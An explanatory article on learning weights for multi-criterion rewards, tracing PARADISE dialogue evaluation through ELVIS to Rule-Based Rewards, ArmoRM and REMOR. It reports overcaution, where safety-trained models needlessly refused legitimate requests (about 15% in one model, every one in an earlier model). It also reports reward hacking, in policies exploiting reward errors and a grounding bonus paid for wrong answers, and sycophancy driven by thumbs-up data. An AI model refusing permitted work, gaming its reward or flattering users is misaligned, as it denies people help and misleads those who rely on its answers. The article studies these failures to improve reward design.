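# Learning the weights of several evaluation criteria from noisy outcomes in reward modelling

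## How do several judgements of a response become one reward?

In reward modelling, developers build a numerical measure of how good an AI system's outputs are and use it to train the system to produce better ones. Much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because a program can check only some of what people ask of them. A program can run code against tests, but it cannot as easily check whether an explanation of a tax rule was clear or whether advice about a medicine was safe. Developers therefore score each response on several criteria and combine the scores into one number, usually by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. They must either set the weights themselves or learn them from data. A working product produces plenty of data, such as thumbs-up clicks, returning users and code changes that a team merges, but these are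 weak evidence of whether any particular response was good.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. In each round it writes responses to a batch of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The scorer may be a program that compares answers with a key. For open-ended requests it is often a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how good a response is, but it can also be a general-purpose language model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the policy wrote 16 responses to each medical or scientific question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored them against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that question. The training algorithm then compared each score with the average of the 16 and favoured the responses that scored above it.

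The update can use only one number per response. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace this family of algorithms to a single objective, the expected reward, which is the average of the reward R over all the responses the policy might write, weighted by their probability. To raise that average, the algorithm samples responses and multiplies each one's R by the direction of change that would make the response more likely. A list of scores cannot replace R in that product, and it doesn't settle which of two responses is better when one is more correct and the other friendlier. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) formulates the problem as several simultaneous maximisations, which in general have no common solution, and describes the weighted sum as the dominant practical workaround.

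Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained hard enough against one will exploit them. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Training then maximises the reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a number the developers choose. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models gives the best policy under this rule, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

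Suppose the starting model gives a curt answer 75% of the time and a warm one 25%, and the warm one scores one point higher. The warm answer's share rises to 27% with β at 10, 48% with β at 1, and 95% with β at 0.25. A lower β means more optimisation pressure, so any error in the reward has a larger effect on the model's answers.

According to Lambert, many recipes for training models to reason or use tools now leave out the penalty, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He argues that a program that checks answers is harder for a policy to exploit than a trained reward model is. In one of his own group's recipes, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the group set β to zero.

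### The weighted sum

With k criteria, the composite score of a response is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is a criterion score and each w is its weight. Take an assistant whose answers get marks from 0 to 10 for correctness, clarity and friendliness. A user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is accurate and brusque. Answer B is warm and easy to follow but vague about the number of days.

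| | Correctness | Clarity | Friendliness | R with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | R with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Answer B | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Training pushes the policy towards answers like A under the first set of weights and towards answers like B under the second. Moving just 0.05 of weight from correctness to friendliness in the first set, which gives (0.55, 0.2, 0.25), is enough to put B ahead by 6.95 to 6.90.

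A change of scale can do the same. If the weights stay at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 but the friendliness judge marks out of 20, A gets 6 for friendliness and B gets 18. The totals become 7.8 for A and 8.6 for B, the same as with a friendliness weight of 0.4 on the old scale. Weights therefore mean little unless one knows the scales, and a criterion's effective weight, the amount by which it moves the total in practice, depends on how widely its scores vary.

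Real training runs sometimes combine scores with mismatched scales. In one *SAW* (2026) task, which teaches a model to call software tools, the format score is either 0 or 1, while the correctness score runs from −3 to 3. The paper's baseline method adds the two with equal weights, so going from the lowest to the highest correctness score changes the total six times as much as doing the same for format. The term "equal weights" is therefore misleading, although this balance may well be right for the task.

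The sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. With the first set of weights, a clear, friendly answer that is entirely wrong (0, 10, 10) scores 4.0, the same as a half-right, moderately clear, unfriendly one (5, 5, 0). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a model that uses tools, describes a reward of this form: correctness, plus a bonus for grounding, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and excess actions. This reward shaped behaviour better than correctness alone had, but the model received the grounding bonus even when its answer was wrong.

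Researchers disagree about how many kinds of goal a single reward can represent. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that it can represent a wide variety, including weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this claim in reply. Part of the difficulty comes from using a plain weighted sum. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives fairness between several users as a preference that such a sum cannot always express, so researchers use nonlinear formulas for it.

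### From scores to choices

Developers can work backwards from people's choices to the weights, provided they have a model of how scores turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

an S-shaped function of the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives 50%. In the rice example the first set of weights puts A ahead by 0.4, which makes A the choice of about 60% of people. The second set puts A behind by 1.4, and its share falls to about 20%. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither figure, since only the gap enters the formula.

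Fitting the weights means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that when the reward is a weighted sum, this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the differences in criterion scores. For A and B the differences are +3, −1 and −6. Each choice of A is weak evidence that correctness counts for a lot compared with the other two criteria, and a few hundred such choices begin to narrow the range of plausible weights. Doubling all three weights would keep A ahead but raise its predicted share from 60% to 69%. Large fitted weights therefore indicate that people choose consistently, while small ones indicate that the scores explain their choices poorly.

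If the two responses always tie on a criterion, that criterion contributes nothing to the fit, and its weight could be anything. This is a problem with long rubrics. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts from a rubric of 329 items, many of which describe behaviour that rarely or never arose in its experiments, so the data offered little information about their weights.

Ordinary reward models also compute a weighted sum. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and a last layer multiplies each by a coefficient and adds up the results. Developers usually train the whole network together, and nobody knows what most of the 4,096 numbers stand for. A composite score built from three named criteria is much less flexible, but a person can read its weights and dispute them.

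### Where the weights come from

Setting weights by hand is common, and Shen and colleagues treat manual tuning as one drawback of a weighted sum. *O-Researcher* (2026), a system that writes research reports, gives a weight of 0.6 to report quality and 0.2 each to tool use and format, arguing that quality deserves more emphasis.

A language model can assign the weights instead. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o reads each question and its criteria before training begins and returns weights that sum to one. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and set the weights for those labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They divided the total weight of the criteria a response met by the sum of all the weights, so a response that met an essential and an optional criterion but missed an important one would score 1.3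 out of 2.0, or 0.65. They also tried giving the judge the whole labelled rubric and asking for one overall score. That removes the need to tune weights, but the judge must still weigh the criteria against each other, in a way no one can inspect.

The weights can also be fitted to preferences or rankings. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which concerns image generators, needs only about 256 pairs of images with a human choice between them. Two other methods use rankings made without human choices between responses. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the model to be trained both scores and ranks the responses, so the fitted weights summarise that model's own preferences. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) derives its rankings from written rules about how the assistant should behave, and picks weights that make the total reward reproduce those rankings.

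The remaining source is what users do after they receive a response. A company can log each answer's criterion scores and its outcome, such as whether the user gave a thumbs-up, and fit the weights that best predict the outcome. The calculation resembles the one for preferences, but in a side-by-side comparison one person judges two answers to the same prompt, so that person's general generosity cancels out. A logged thumbs-up comes from one person who saw one answer, so the fit has to allow for how generous the user is and how easy the question was.

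User feedback can also enter the reward as one more score in the sum, which then needs its own weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way, and notes that the relative weighting of reward signals shapes a model's behaviour.

### Why outcome signals are noisy

Most users leave without rating the answer. If one in a hundred clicks thumbs up or down, a hundred thousand answers yield a thousand labels. Other outcomes arrive late. A team may merge a code change weeks after the assistant wrote it, by which time a reviewer has rewritten half of it. The users who respond are also unrepresentative, since someone delighted or annoyed has more reason to click than someone who just got what they came for. And clicks depend on much besides quality, such as a slow connection or the user's dislike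 of a true answer.

Some of these faults do more harm than others. A slow connection affects good and bad answers alike, so its effect mostly averages out as the data grow, but the effect of users' liking for agreement does not. OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. If the users who ask about rice reward warmth regardless of accuracy, fitting the weights to their clicks will give friendliness a high weight, and collecting more clicks will make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

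Even weights that fit well can become unreliable, because developers fit them to responses from one version of the policy and training then changes the policy. Shen and colleagues note that with trained reward models, the gap between score and intended quality tends to widen as the policy moves away from its starting point. "Weight drift" can mean that fixed weights stop predicting outcomes as the policy changes, or that the weights change when developers refit them to outcomes from the changed policy.

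## How were weights first learned from user satisfaction?

Researchers were fitting weights to users' ratings of telephone systems in the 1990s, long before chat assistants existed. A caller might ask for a train time, and the system would recognise the words and select a reply. A system could be accurate but slow, or fast but error-prone, and researchers had no agreed way to weigh these qualities against each other.

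*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) starts from Danieli and Gerbino's 1995 comparison of two Italian train-timetable systems. Agent A confirmed what it had heard with a separate yes-or-no question. Agent B included the check in its next question, for instance by asking what time the caller wanted to leave a named city. Danieli and Gerbino found that A completed more requests but took about twice as long, and they could not tell which difference mattered more. Walker had already proposed a weighted sum of success and costs, but Walker, Litman and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* that this proposal gave no way to compute the weights. PARADISE asks callers how satisfied they were and finds the weights that best predict their answers.

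### The formula

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, each c is a cost such as the number of utterances, and α and the w's are the weights. To compute κ, the evaluator lists the facts that caller and system must exchange. The timetable task has four: departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. The evaluator then compares the facts exchanged in each conversation with the correct ones:

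κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of facts that the system got right, and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance. In the paper's invented data, agent A gets 79.5% right and agent B 59%, and P(E) is 7.9%, so κ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. Correcting for chance makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, since a system that guesses between morning and evening is right half the time. Pooling all four facts lowers P(E) and so inflates κ for both agents. For departure city alone, P(E) is 26.5% and A's κ is 0.70.

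N standardises each measure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a sample where conversations average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a conversation of 23 utterances scores −0.83. This puts all the measures on one scale, so each fitted weight is an effective weight, which gives the change in predicted satisfaction when its measure moves by one standard deviation. If every caller in the sample succeeds, the data cannot determine a weight for task success, just as they cannot determine one for a criterion on which two responses always tie.

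### The timetable example

The worked example has 16 imaginary users, eight for each agent, who give satisfaction ratings from 1 to 6. Walker and colleagues first regress the ratings on κ, the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances, which are those spent sorting out a misunderstanding. Only κ and repairs turn out to be significant. Utterances drop out partly because they carry almost the same information as repairs (the correlation is 0.91). A second regression gives

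Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

and accounts for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Applied to the averages for each agent, it works out as follows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average κ in this sample | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average number of repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| Contribution of task success | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Contribution of repairs | −0.54 | +0.54 |
| Performance | −0.44 | +0.44 |

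B scores higher overall than A even though it gets fewer facts right. A is about 0.25 standard deviations above average on task success but about 0.7 above average on repairs, which lower the score and have nearly twice the weight of task success. With so few users, the difference is not statistically significant (p < .07), and the paper reports it only as a trend.

The ratings alone showed that users preferred agent B, whose users gave an average of 3.5 against 2 for A. The regression adds an explanation of that preference and a formula that can score conversations nobody has rated. Walker and colleagues also use the formula to score parts of a conversation. For the exchanges that correct a misheard departure city, B's method scores 0.45 and A's −0.28. This use assumes that each factor matters as much within part of a call as it does over the whole call, which they say still needs testing.

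The sum also assumes additivity, meaning that the value of a change in one measure does not depend on the level of the others. Ten repairs must lower the score by the same amount whether or not the caller ends up with the right train. Walker and colleagues adopted an additive formula because task success and the costs appeared to be independent in this sense. They said that future data on satisfaction, or on people's willingness to pay for or use a system, might show otherwise. Researchers might then need to transform the data, rework the model or add interaction terms, which let the effect of one measure depend on another. Walker and colleagues also warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks.

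### How much of satisfaction the weights explained

Satisfaction was harder to predict for real callers than for imaginary ones. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, which studied a train-schedule system called TOOT, speech recognition, task success and elapsed time together explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction. *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Walker, Passonneau and Boland, 2001) used 662 conversations and explained 37%. Adding measures of each utterance's purpose, such as asking or confirming, explained another five percentage points. Satisfaction also seems to be much harder to predict than task success. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model that predicted satisfaction with 34.4% accuracy and task success with 94.7%.

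The method did worse on conversations between people. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues (2011), in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, applied it to recorded calls in which patrons of a New York library for blind readers asked a librarian for books. Two annotators listened to each call and judged how satisfied the patron sounded. The researchers concluded that success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. The call with the lowest success rate, 62.5%, had the highest satisfaction score, 4.7 out of 5. Two other features helped somewhat. One was how often the speakers talked over each other when not discussing a book request, which may be a sign of rapport. The other was the number of open-ended requests, such as one for anything by a given author.

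Librarians met more than 90% of requests and every satisfaction score lay between 3.8 and 4.7, which left little variation to explain. The regressions also had too many measures for the number of calls. With the 15 best measures, the fit explained 53% of the variance in the 50 training calls and 79% when refitted to the 26 test calls, but 15 columns of random numbers would on average explain 60% of the variance in 26 ratings. The coefficients differed greatly between the two sets of calls, and task success, among the strongest predictors in the first, was not significant in the second, so a reward that used either set of weights would have reflected chance patterns in its sample.

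### From measuring systems to training them

Walker, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000), used a fitted formula as a reward. Her system, ELVIS, read people their email over the phone. It had to decide whether to lead the conversation or let the caller lead, how to summarise a folder, and what to do when several messages matched a request. For 219 calls by 73 people it made these choices at random, and after each call the user filled in a satisfaction survey. The regression gave, in standardised units,

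Performance = 0.27·completion + 0.54·recognition − 0.09·interruptions + 0.15·rejections

It explained 39% of the variance, and about the same share in held-out calls. "Completion" here is the caller's opinion of whether the task was done. Walker preferred it to κ because earlier results had suggested that perceived success predicts satisfaction better than actual success.

Each call's score on this formula then became the reward for its final state. The learning algorithm worked backwards from the ends of the calls, estimating the value of each earlier choice from what tended to follow it. It learned a strategy in which the system led the conversation, read out the first matching message straight away and, in most situations, gave short summaries. Six new users then made 18 calls to the trained system. Their average satisfaction was 31.7 out of 40, compared with 27.5 during training, a difference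 that was just significant (p = .047).

The test was small, and part of the gain comes from the choice of baseline, because the training calls in which ELVIS led the conversation had already averaged 28.9. The formula also explains little of the improvement. Recognition, which had the largest weight, stayed at about 0.8 and interruptions became more frequent, while completion rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

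The positive weight on rejections is odd, since a rejection tells the caller that the system has not understood, and few callers probably liked that. The recognition score probably already takes rejections into account, so the separate term corrects for the overlap. This is harmless when predicting satisfaction, but as part of a reward it rewards the system for failing to understand. ELVIS could not exploit this because its handling of rejections was fixed, but a policy with more freedom might have.

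Walker noted that what the system could learn depended on the choice of reward. Callers could finish the tasks with any version of ELVIS, so rewarding completion alone would have shown no difference between strategies. In an early description of weight drift, she also expected the formula to change over time as users gained experience and their preferences shifted.

Rieser and Lemon wanted to train a music player for cars before any such system existed, so they had six hidden operators play the part of the machine for 21 users in a driving simulator. The operators sometimes responded poorly. In one exchange reproduced in *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (Rieser and Lemon, 2008), a user asks for Madonna and the operator puts 1,711 items on the screen. Rieser and Lemon used the users' ratings of how easy the task was to fit a reward that penalised each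 turn of conversation and gave credit for completing the task and presenting results well.

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, fitted a curve that scores presentation by the number of items on the screen. The score rises to a peak at about 15 items and then falls, because a driver wants some choice but not a long list. A single linear weight, as used in PARADISE, cannot express this rise and fall.

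The regression behind the overall reward explained only 12% of the variance in the ratings, but the trained system still did well. Seventeen people tried both it and a version that imitated the average human operator. The trained system showed about 9 items at a time, compared with 52 for the imitation, and users rated its tasks easier (5.5 against 4.8). Weights this rough can evidently be good enough when the existing behaviour is bad and the errors are large. They may be much less useful for choosing between two good systems.

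Rieser and Lemon then refitted the weights to the new ratings, which few others had done.

| Ratings of | Completion | Presentation | Each turn | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 12% |
| Imitation of the operators | none | 0.54 | −0.34 | 55% |
| Trained system | none | 0.49 | −0.36 | 48% |

Rieser and Lemon call the reward relatively stable. The signs of the weights hold, but the weight on presentation grew more than fivefold, and completion dropped out because almost everyone in the later test completed the tasks. The weights in the last two rows are nearly identical although the two systems behaved very differently, so changing the policy had little effect on them in this case. The large change came between the human operators and the working software, but by then Rieser and Lemon had also switched from German to English and from speech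 to typing, and the effects of these changes cannot be separated using the data.

They also report that the refitted formula predicts ratings of the trained system with an error of about 15% of the scale. This is only a modest improvement on guessing the average rating every time, which would give an error of about 21%.

### The same method on a coding assistant

PARADISE is still in use. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026), Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues asked programmers to work with GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant built on a language model, to judge whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Two experts had already worked out the correct answers.

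The programmers agreed with the assistant far more often than the experts' answers warranted. They rated its verdicts 3.27 out of 4 on average, but the verdicts scored 0.38 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. They rated the code locations it cited as evidence 3.34, but those locations had an F1 score of 0.20. For example, one requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords. The assistant cited the code for resetting them, and the programmer strongly agreed.

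Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then regressed satisfaction on 21 measures across 32 conversations, removing the least significant measure at each step. Three remained: words per response (−0.58), a label called "given data" (−0.49) and the assistant's taking the initiative (+0.42). Task success was the last measure removed, at p = .134. They conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction, but with only 32 conversations, the regression could easily have missed a modest effect.

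The "given data" weight is also hard to interpret. The researchers took it to mean that users dislike being swamped with information, but the label correlates at 0.98 with the number of turns, which they had dropped as redundant. Users may instead have disliked long conversations. Both readings predict satisfaction equally well, but a system trained to avoid swamping users with information would behave differently from one trained to avoid long conversations.

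Walker had turned such a formula into a reward. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues advise against it: "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expect that training on it would make the assistant's wrong answers more convincing without improving its accuracy.

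## How are weights fitted in current reward models?

PARADISE fits weights to ratings of whole conversations, but developers of reward models for chat assistants more often fit them to comparisons between responses. Of three recent designs that do this, OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards derive their comparisons from a written policy, ArmoRM uses large collections of preferences, and REMOR uses a small set of votes on peer reviews.

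### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI's researchers started with a reward model trained only on annotators' judgements of helpfulness. Its training data contained no unsafe requests, and its scores did not distinguish between good refusals, bad refusals and answers with forbidden content. The researchers wanted to add a written safety policy that assigns each request one of three response types: compliance, a hard refusal or a soft refusal. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for someone who asks about methods of self-harm, declines but acknowledges the person's distress.

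If annotators ranked responses against this policy, they would fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes an experiment in which some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. The researchers instead broke the policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model grades each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, φ. The grader has to be capable. On 518 responses the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

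The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The helpfulness score has a fixed weight of 1, so each w gives the value of a proposition in points of helpfulness. Hard refusals have 20 features, soft refusals 23 and compliance 18. A few features combine several propositions, for example the probability that the response is ideal in every respect.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each prompt with known merits and faults. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer that supplies the forbidden content. The written rules determine their order, so nobody has to rank them. For every pair in which response a should beat response b, the loss is

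max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This is a hinge loss, which is zero when a scores at least one point higher than b. Suppose a is a polite refusal, b is a preachy one, and the helpfulness model slightly prefers b. Below is the calculation for three pairs of weights, using only two features.

| | R_helpful | φ apology | φ judgmental | Total, weights 0 and 0 | Total, weights 0.5 and −0.5 | Total, weights 1 and −1 |
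|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 2.10 |
| Response b | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Hinge loss | | | | 1.30 | 0.45 | 0 |

The middle weights already put the responses in the right order, but the lead is only 0.55, short of the one-point margin, so fitting continues to raise the apology weight and lower the judgmental weight. At 1 and −1 the lead is 1.40, and this pair stops affecting the weights. A Bradley-Terry loss would never reach zero and would keep increasing their magnitudes. The margin therefore helps determine how strongly the rules override the helpfulness score.

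With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers used several thousand prompts but found that about 300 per category were enough for a low error rate. They then trained policies with and without the rule-based reward, and team members judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety signal added | Avoids unsafe content | Avoids needless refusal | F1 |
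|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The model trained on human safety data was the safest of the three, and its lower F1 comes entirely from refusing about 15% of legitimate requests. The model trained with the rule-based reward leads the one with no safety signal by 1.3 points, which is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. In the automated evaluation, which used more prompts, the lead was 2.3 points (94.4 against 92.1).

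An earlier model trained on the human data refused every legitimate request in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for such requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers had to add refusals by hand to get a usable baseline. A rule-based reward avoids this problem because it penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

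The researchers also tried weights set by hand, running from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. Both sets generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted weights. The model trained with the larger set was about as safe as the one trained on human data and made far fewer needless refusals.

These weights are fitted to reproduce a written policy, without any data on user behaviour, so the short apology would keep its weight even if every user hated it. The rules give the same ranking every time, so the main source of error is the grader. Thumbs-up clicks are far noisier, so a company can't use the figure of 300 prompts to estimate how many clicks it would need.

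### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Rule-Based Rewards use different features for different kinds of request, but people have to define the kinds. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that learns how the weights should vary with the prompt.

They argue that safety should have a large weight when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe response, but that when a student wants help with a maths problem, safety hardly matters and helpfulness should dominate. No fixed set of weights can always do both. Suppose that for each of these prompts the fuller of two answers scores 4 points higher on helpfulness and 2 points lower on safety, and that people prefer the fuller answer to the maths question but the more guarded answer to the risky one. Fixed weights rank the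 fuller and more guarded answers the same way for both prompts, so they must get one prompt wrong. Weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety for the maths prompt put the fuller answer ahead by 3.4, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for the risky prompt put it behind by 0.8.

Judges and annotators rarely score consistently across contexts, and prompt-dependent weights partly make up for this. If a safety judge measured expected harm on a single scale, the difference between its scores would be close to zero for the maths answers and large for the risky ones, and fixed weights would be enough.

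ArmoRM starts from a reward model based on Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta, and keeps its parameters frozen. Wang and colleagues add a linear layer that predicts 19 criterion scores, among them helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and fit it to ratings from eight datasets by minimising squared error. They use ratings because converting them to preferences discards information. For example, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

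A second, small network, called the gating network, takes the model's internal representation of the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to one. Its input doesn't include the response, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights.

Before applying the weights, Wang and colleagues correct for length. Most of the criterion scores rise with verbosity, and since no weight can be negative, the sum would favour long answers. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each criterion score:

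adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity

Each λ is chosen so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. If λ is 0.6, a long answer that scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity drops to 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.26. A short answer that scores 0.70 and 0.30 drops only to 0.52, so it now ranks higher. The adjustment acts as a negative weight on verbosity, which the gating network cannot produce. But the correlation is zero only on average over that dataset, and the same λ still penalizes a long answer when a user asks for a detailed guide and may need the length.

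Wang and colleagues train the gating network on pairs of responses using the Bradley-Terry loss, −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice that people made. Because the weights must sum to one, they cannot grow to make the predictions more confident, so a separate multiplier β, which starts at 100, scales the difference between the two scores. If the preferred response scores 0.02 higher, a β of 100 raises its predicted chance of being chosen from 50.5% to 88%, which gives a loss of 0.13.

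In 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.2 as a judge, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from prompt-dependent weights, because ArmoRM also differed from its backbone in its criterion ratings, length correction and preference data.

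Such weights are also harder to check than a fixed set. Anyone can read the 19 weights for a given prompt, but they come from a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and reading its millions of parameters doesn't show why a question about medicine got less weight on honesty than a question about law.

### REMOR and the meaning of a negative weight

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, trained a language model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Eight of their nine criteria each measure the share of a review's sentences that do one thing, such as criticise, praise, give an example or suggest a solution. The ninth, METEOR, measures how closely the review's wording matches the manuscript's, as a proxy for relevance. They set the weights using votes from people who had compared two reviews of the same paper and judged one better or both equal.

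A standard Bradley-Terry fit gave negative weights to five of the nine criteria, including criticism and examples. Taechoyotin and Acuna considered these "not qualitatively sensible" and switched to a version that allows ties and rules out negative weights. They also tried other methods, and the results differed widely. F1 here measures how well each fit predicted votes in cross-validation.

| Method | Criticism | Examples | Suggestions | METEOR | F1 |
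|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.20 | −0.74 | 0.54 | 1.21 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression with cross-validation | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Constrained optimisation | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 2.27 | 0.36 |
| Regression with ties, no negative weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 19.09 | 0.55 |

The methods use different scales, so only the signs and relative sizes of the weights can be compared across rows. The weight on criticism is negative in the first row, but in the third it is positive and the second largest of these four. Chance is a likely explanation for the negative weights, because the reported cross-validation used only 130 samples.

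Taechoyotin and Acuna offer another explanation, that people find criticism unpleasant and mark it down even though reviewer guidelines ask for it. The negative weight would then describe the voters correctly but still be a poor training target, because a policy could raise its reward by pointing out fewer flaws.

A negative weight can also arise when criteria overlap, as probably happened with the rejections in ELVIS. In REMOR, one sentence can count as both criticism and suggestion. Suppose every suggestion is also a criticism, and voters value a criticism with a suggested fix at +1 and a criticism without one at −1. The value of a review is then 2 × suggestions − criticisms. The fitted weight on criticism is −1, even though these voters welcome criticism that comes with a fix. Forcing that weight to zero would remove the penalty for criticism without a fix and make the reward less accurate.

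Whether to rule out negative weights therefore depends on their cause. If the cause is chance, the constraint adds sensible prior knowledge and can improve predictions. REMOR's constrained fit did predict votes better, but it also handled ties differently, so the constraint may not explain the improvement. If voters really do dislike something that reviews ought to contain, the constraint is a decision to overrule them, and developers should say so. If the cause is overlapping criteria, it is better to redefine them, for instance by counting bare complaints separately. Some criteria, such as verbosity or judgmental language, ought to have negative weights. Refitting on random subsets of the votes would help to identify weights that are negative by chance, since a sign that changes between subsets has little support in the data.

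How developers remove negative weights also matters. For the standard regression, Taechoyotin and Acuna rescaled the finished weights so that the lowest became zero, which turned criticism's −0.20 into 0.66. F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Adding the same amount to every weight, unlike adding it to every total, changes the predictions because it favours whichever review scores higher across all the criteria combined, a preference the votes didn't support. Refitting the weights with negative values ruled out avoids this problem.

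For training, they rescaled the weights from the constrained fit to sum to nine and raised the zeros to 0.01 so that no criterion dropped out. METEOR received 8.67 of the nine points, suggestions 0.16 and importance 0.11. METEOR's weight is so large partly because its scores are small. Human reviews average 0.026 on METEOR, against 0.21 for criticism. Even with such low scores, METEOR supplies about four-fifths of the average human review's reward.

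Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model, REMOR-H, on these weights and another, REMOR-U, on equal weights. REMOR-H raised its METEOR score to 0.063, which accounts for about 83% of its advantage in reward over human reviews. Its reviews were often too long and repetitive, which the researchers attributed to the emphasis on METEOR. They judged REMOR-U's reviews to be better, based on their own reading, and say that a blinded evaluation by experts should confirm the findings.

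### Training preferences and criteria together

Weights are of little use if the criterion scores are poor, and good ratings on several criteria are expensive. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses plentiful preference data to improve the criterion scores. Its language model has two output layers, known as heads. One produces a single preference score and the other produces a score for each criterion. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss for the first head and the squared error for the second. Unlike in ArmoRM, the underlying model is trained too, so both kinds of data shape the features that the heads share. The two datasets need not share any prompts.

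One of their tests was *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which checks whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer when a wrong one is longer or better formatted. In an example from that paper, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

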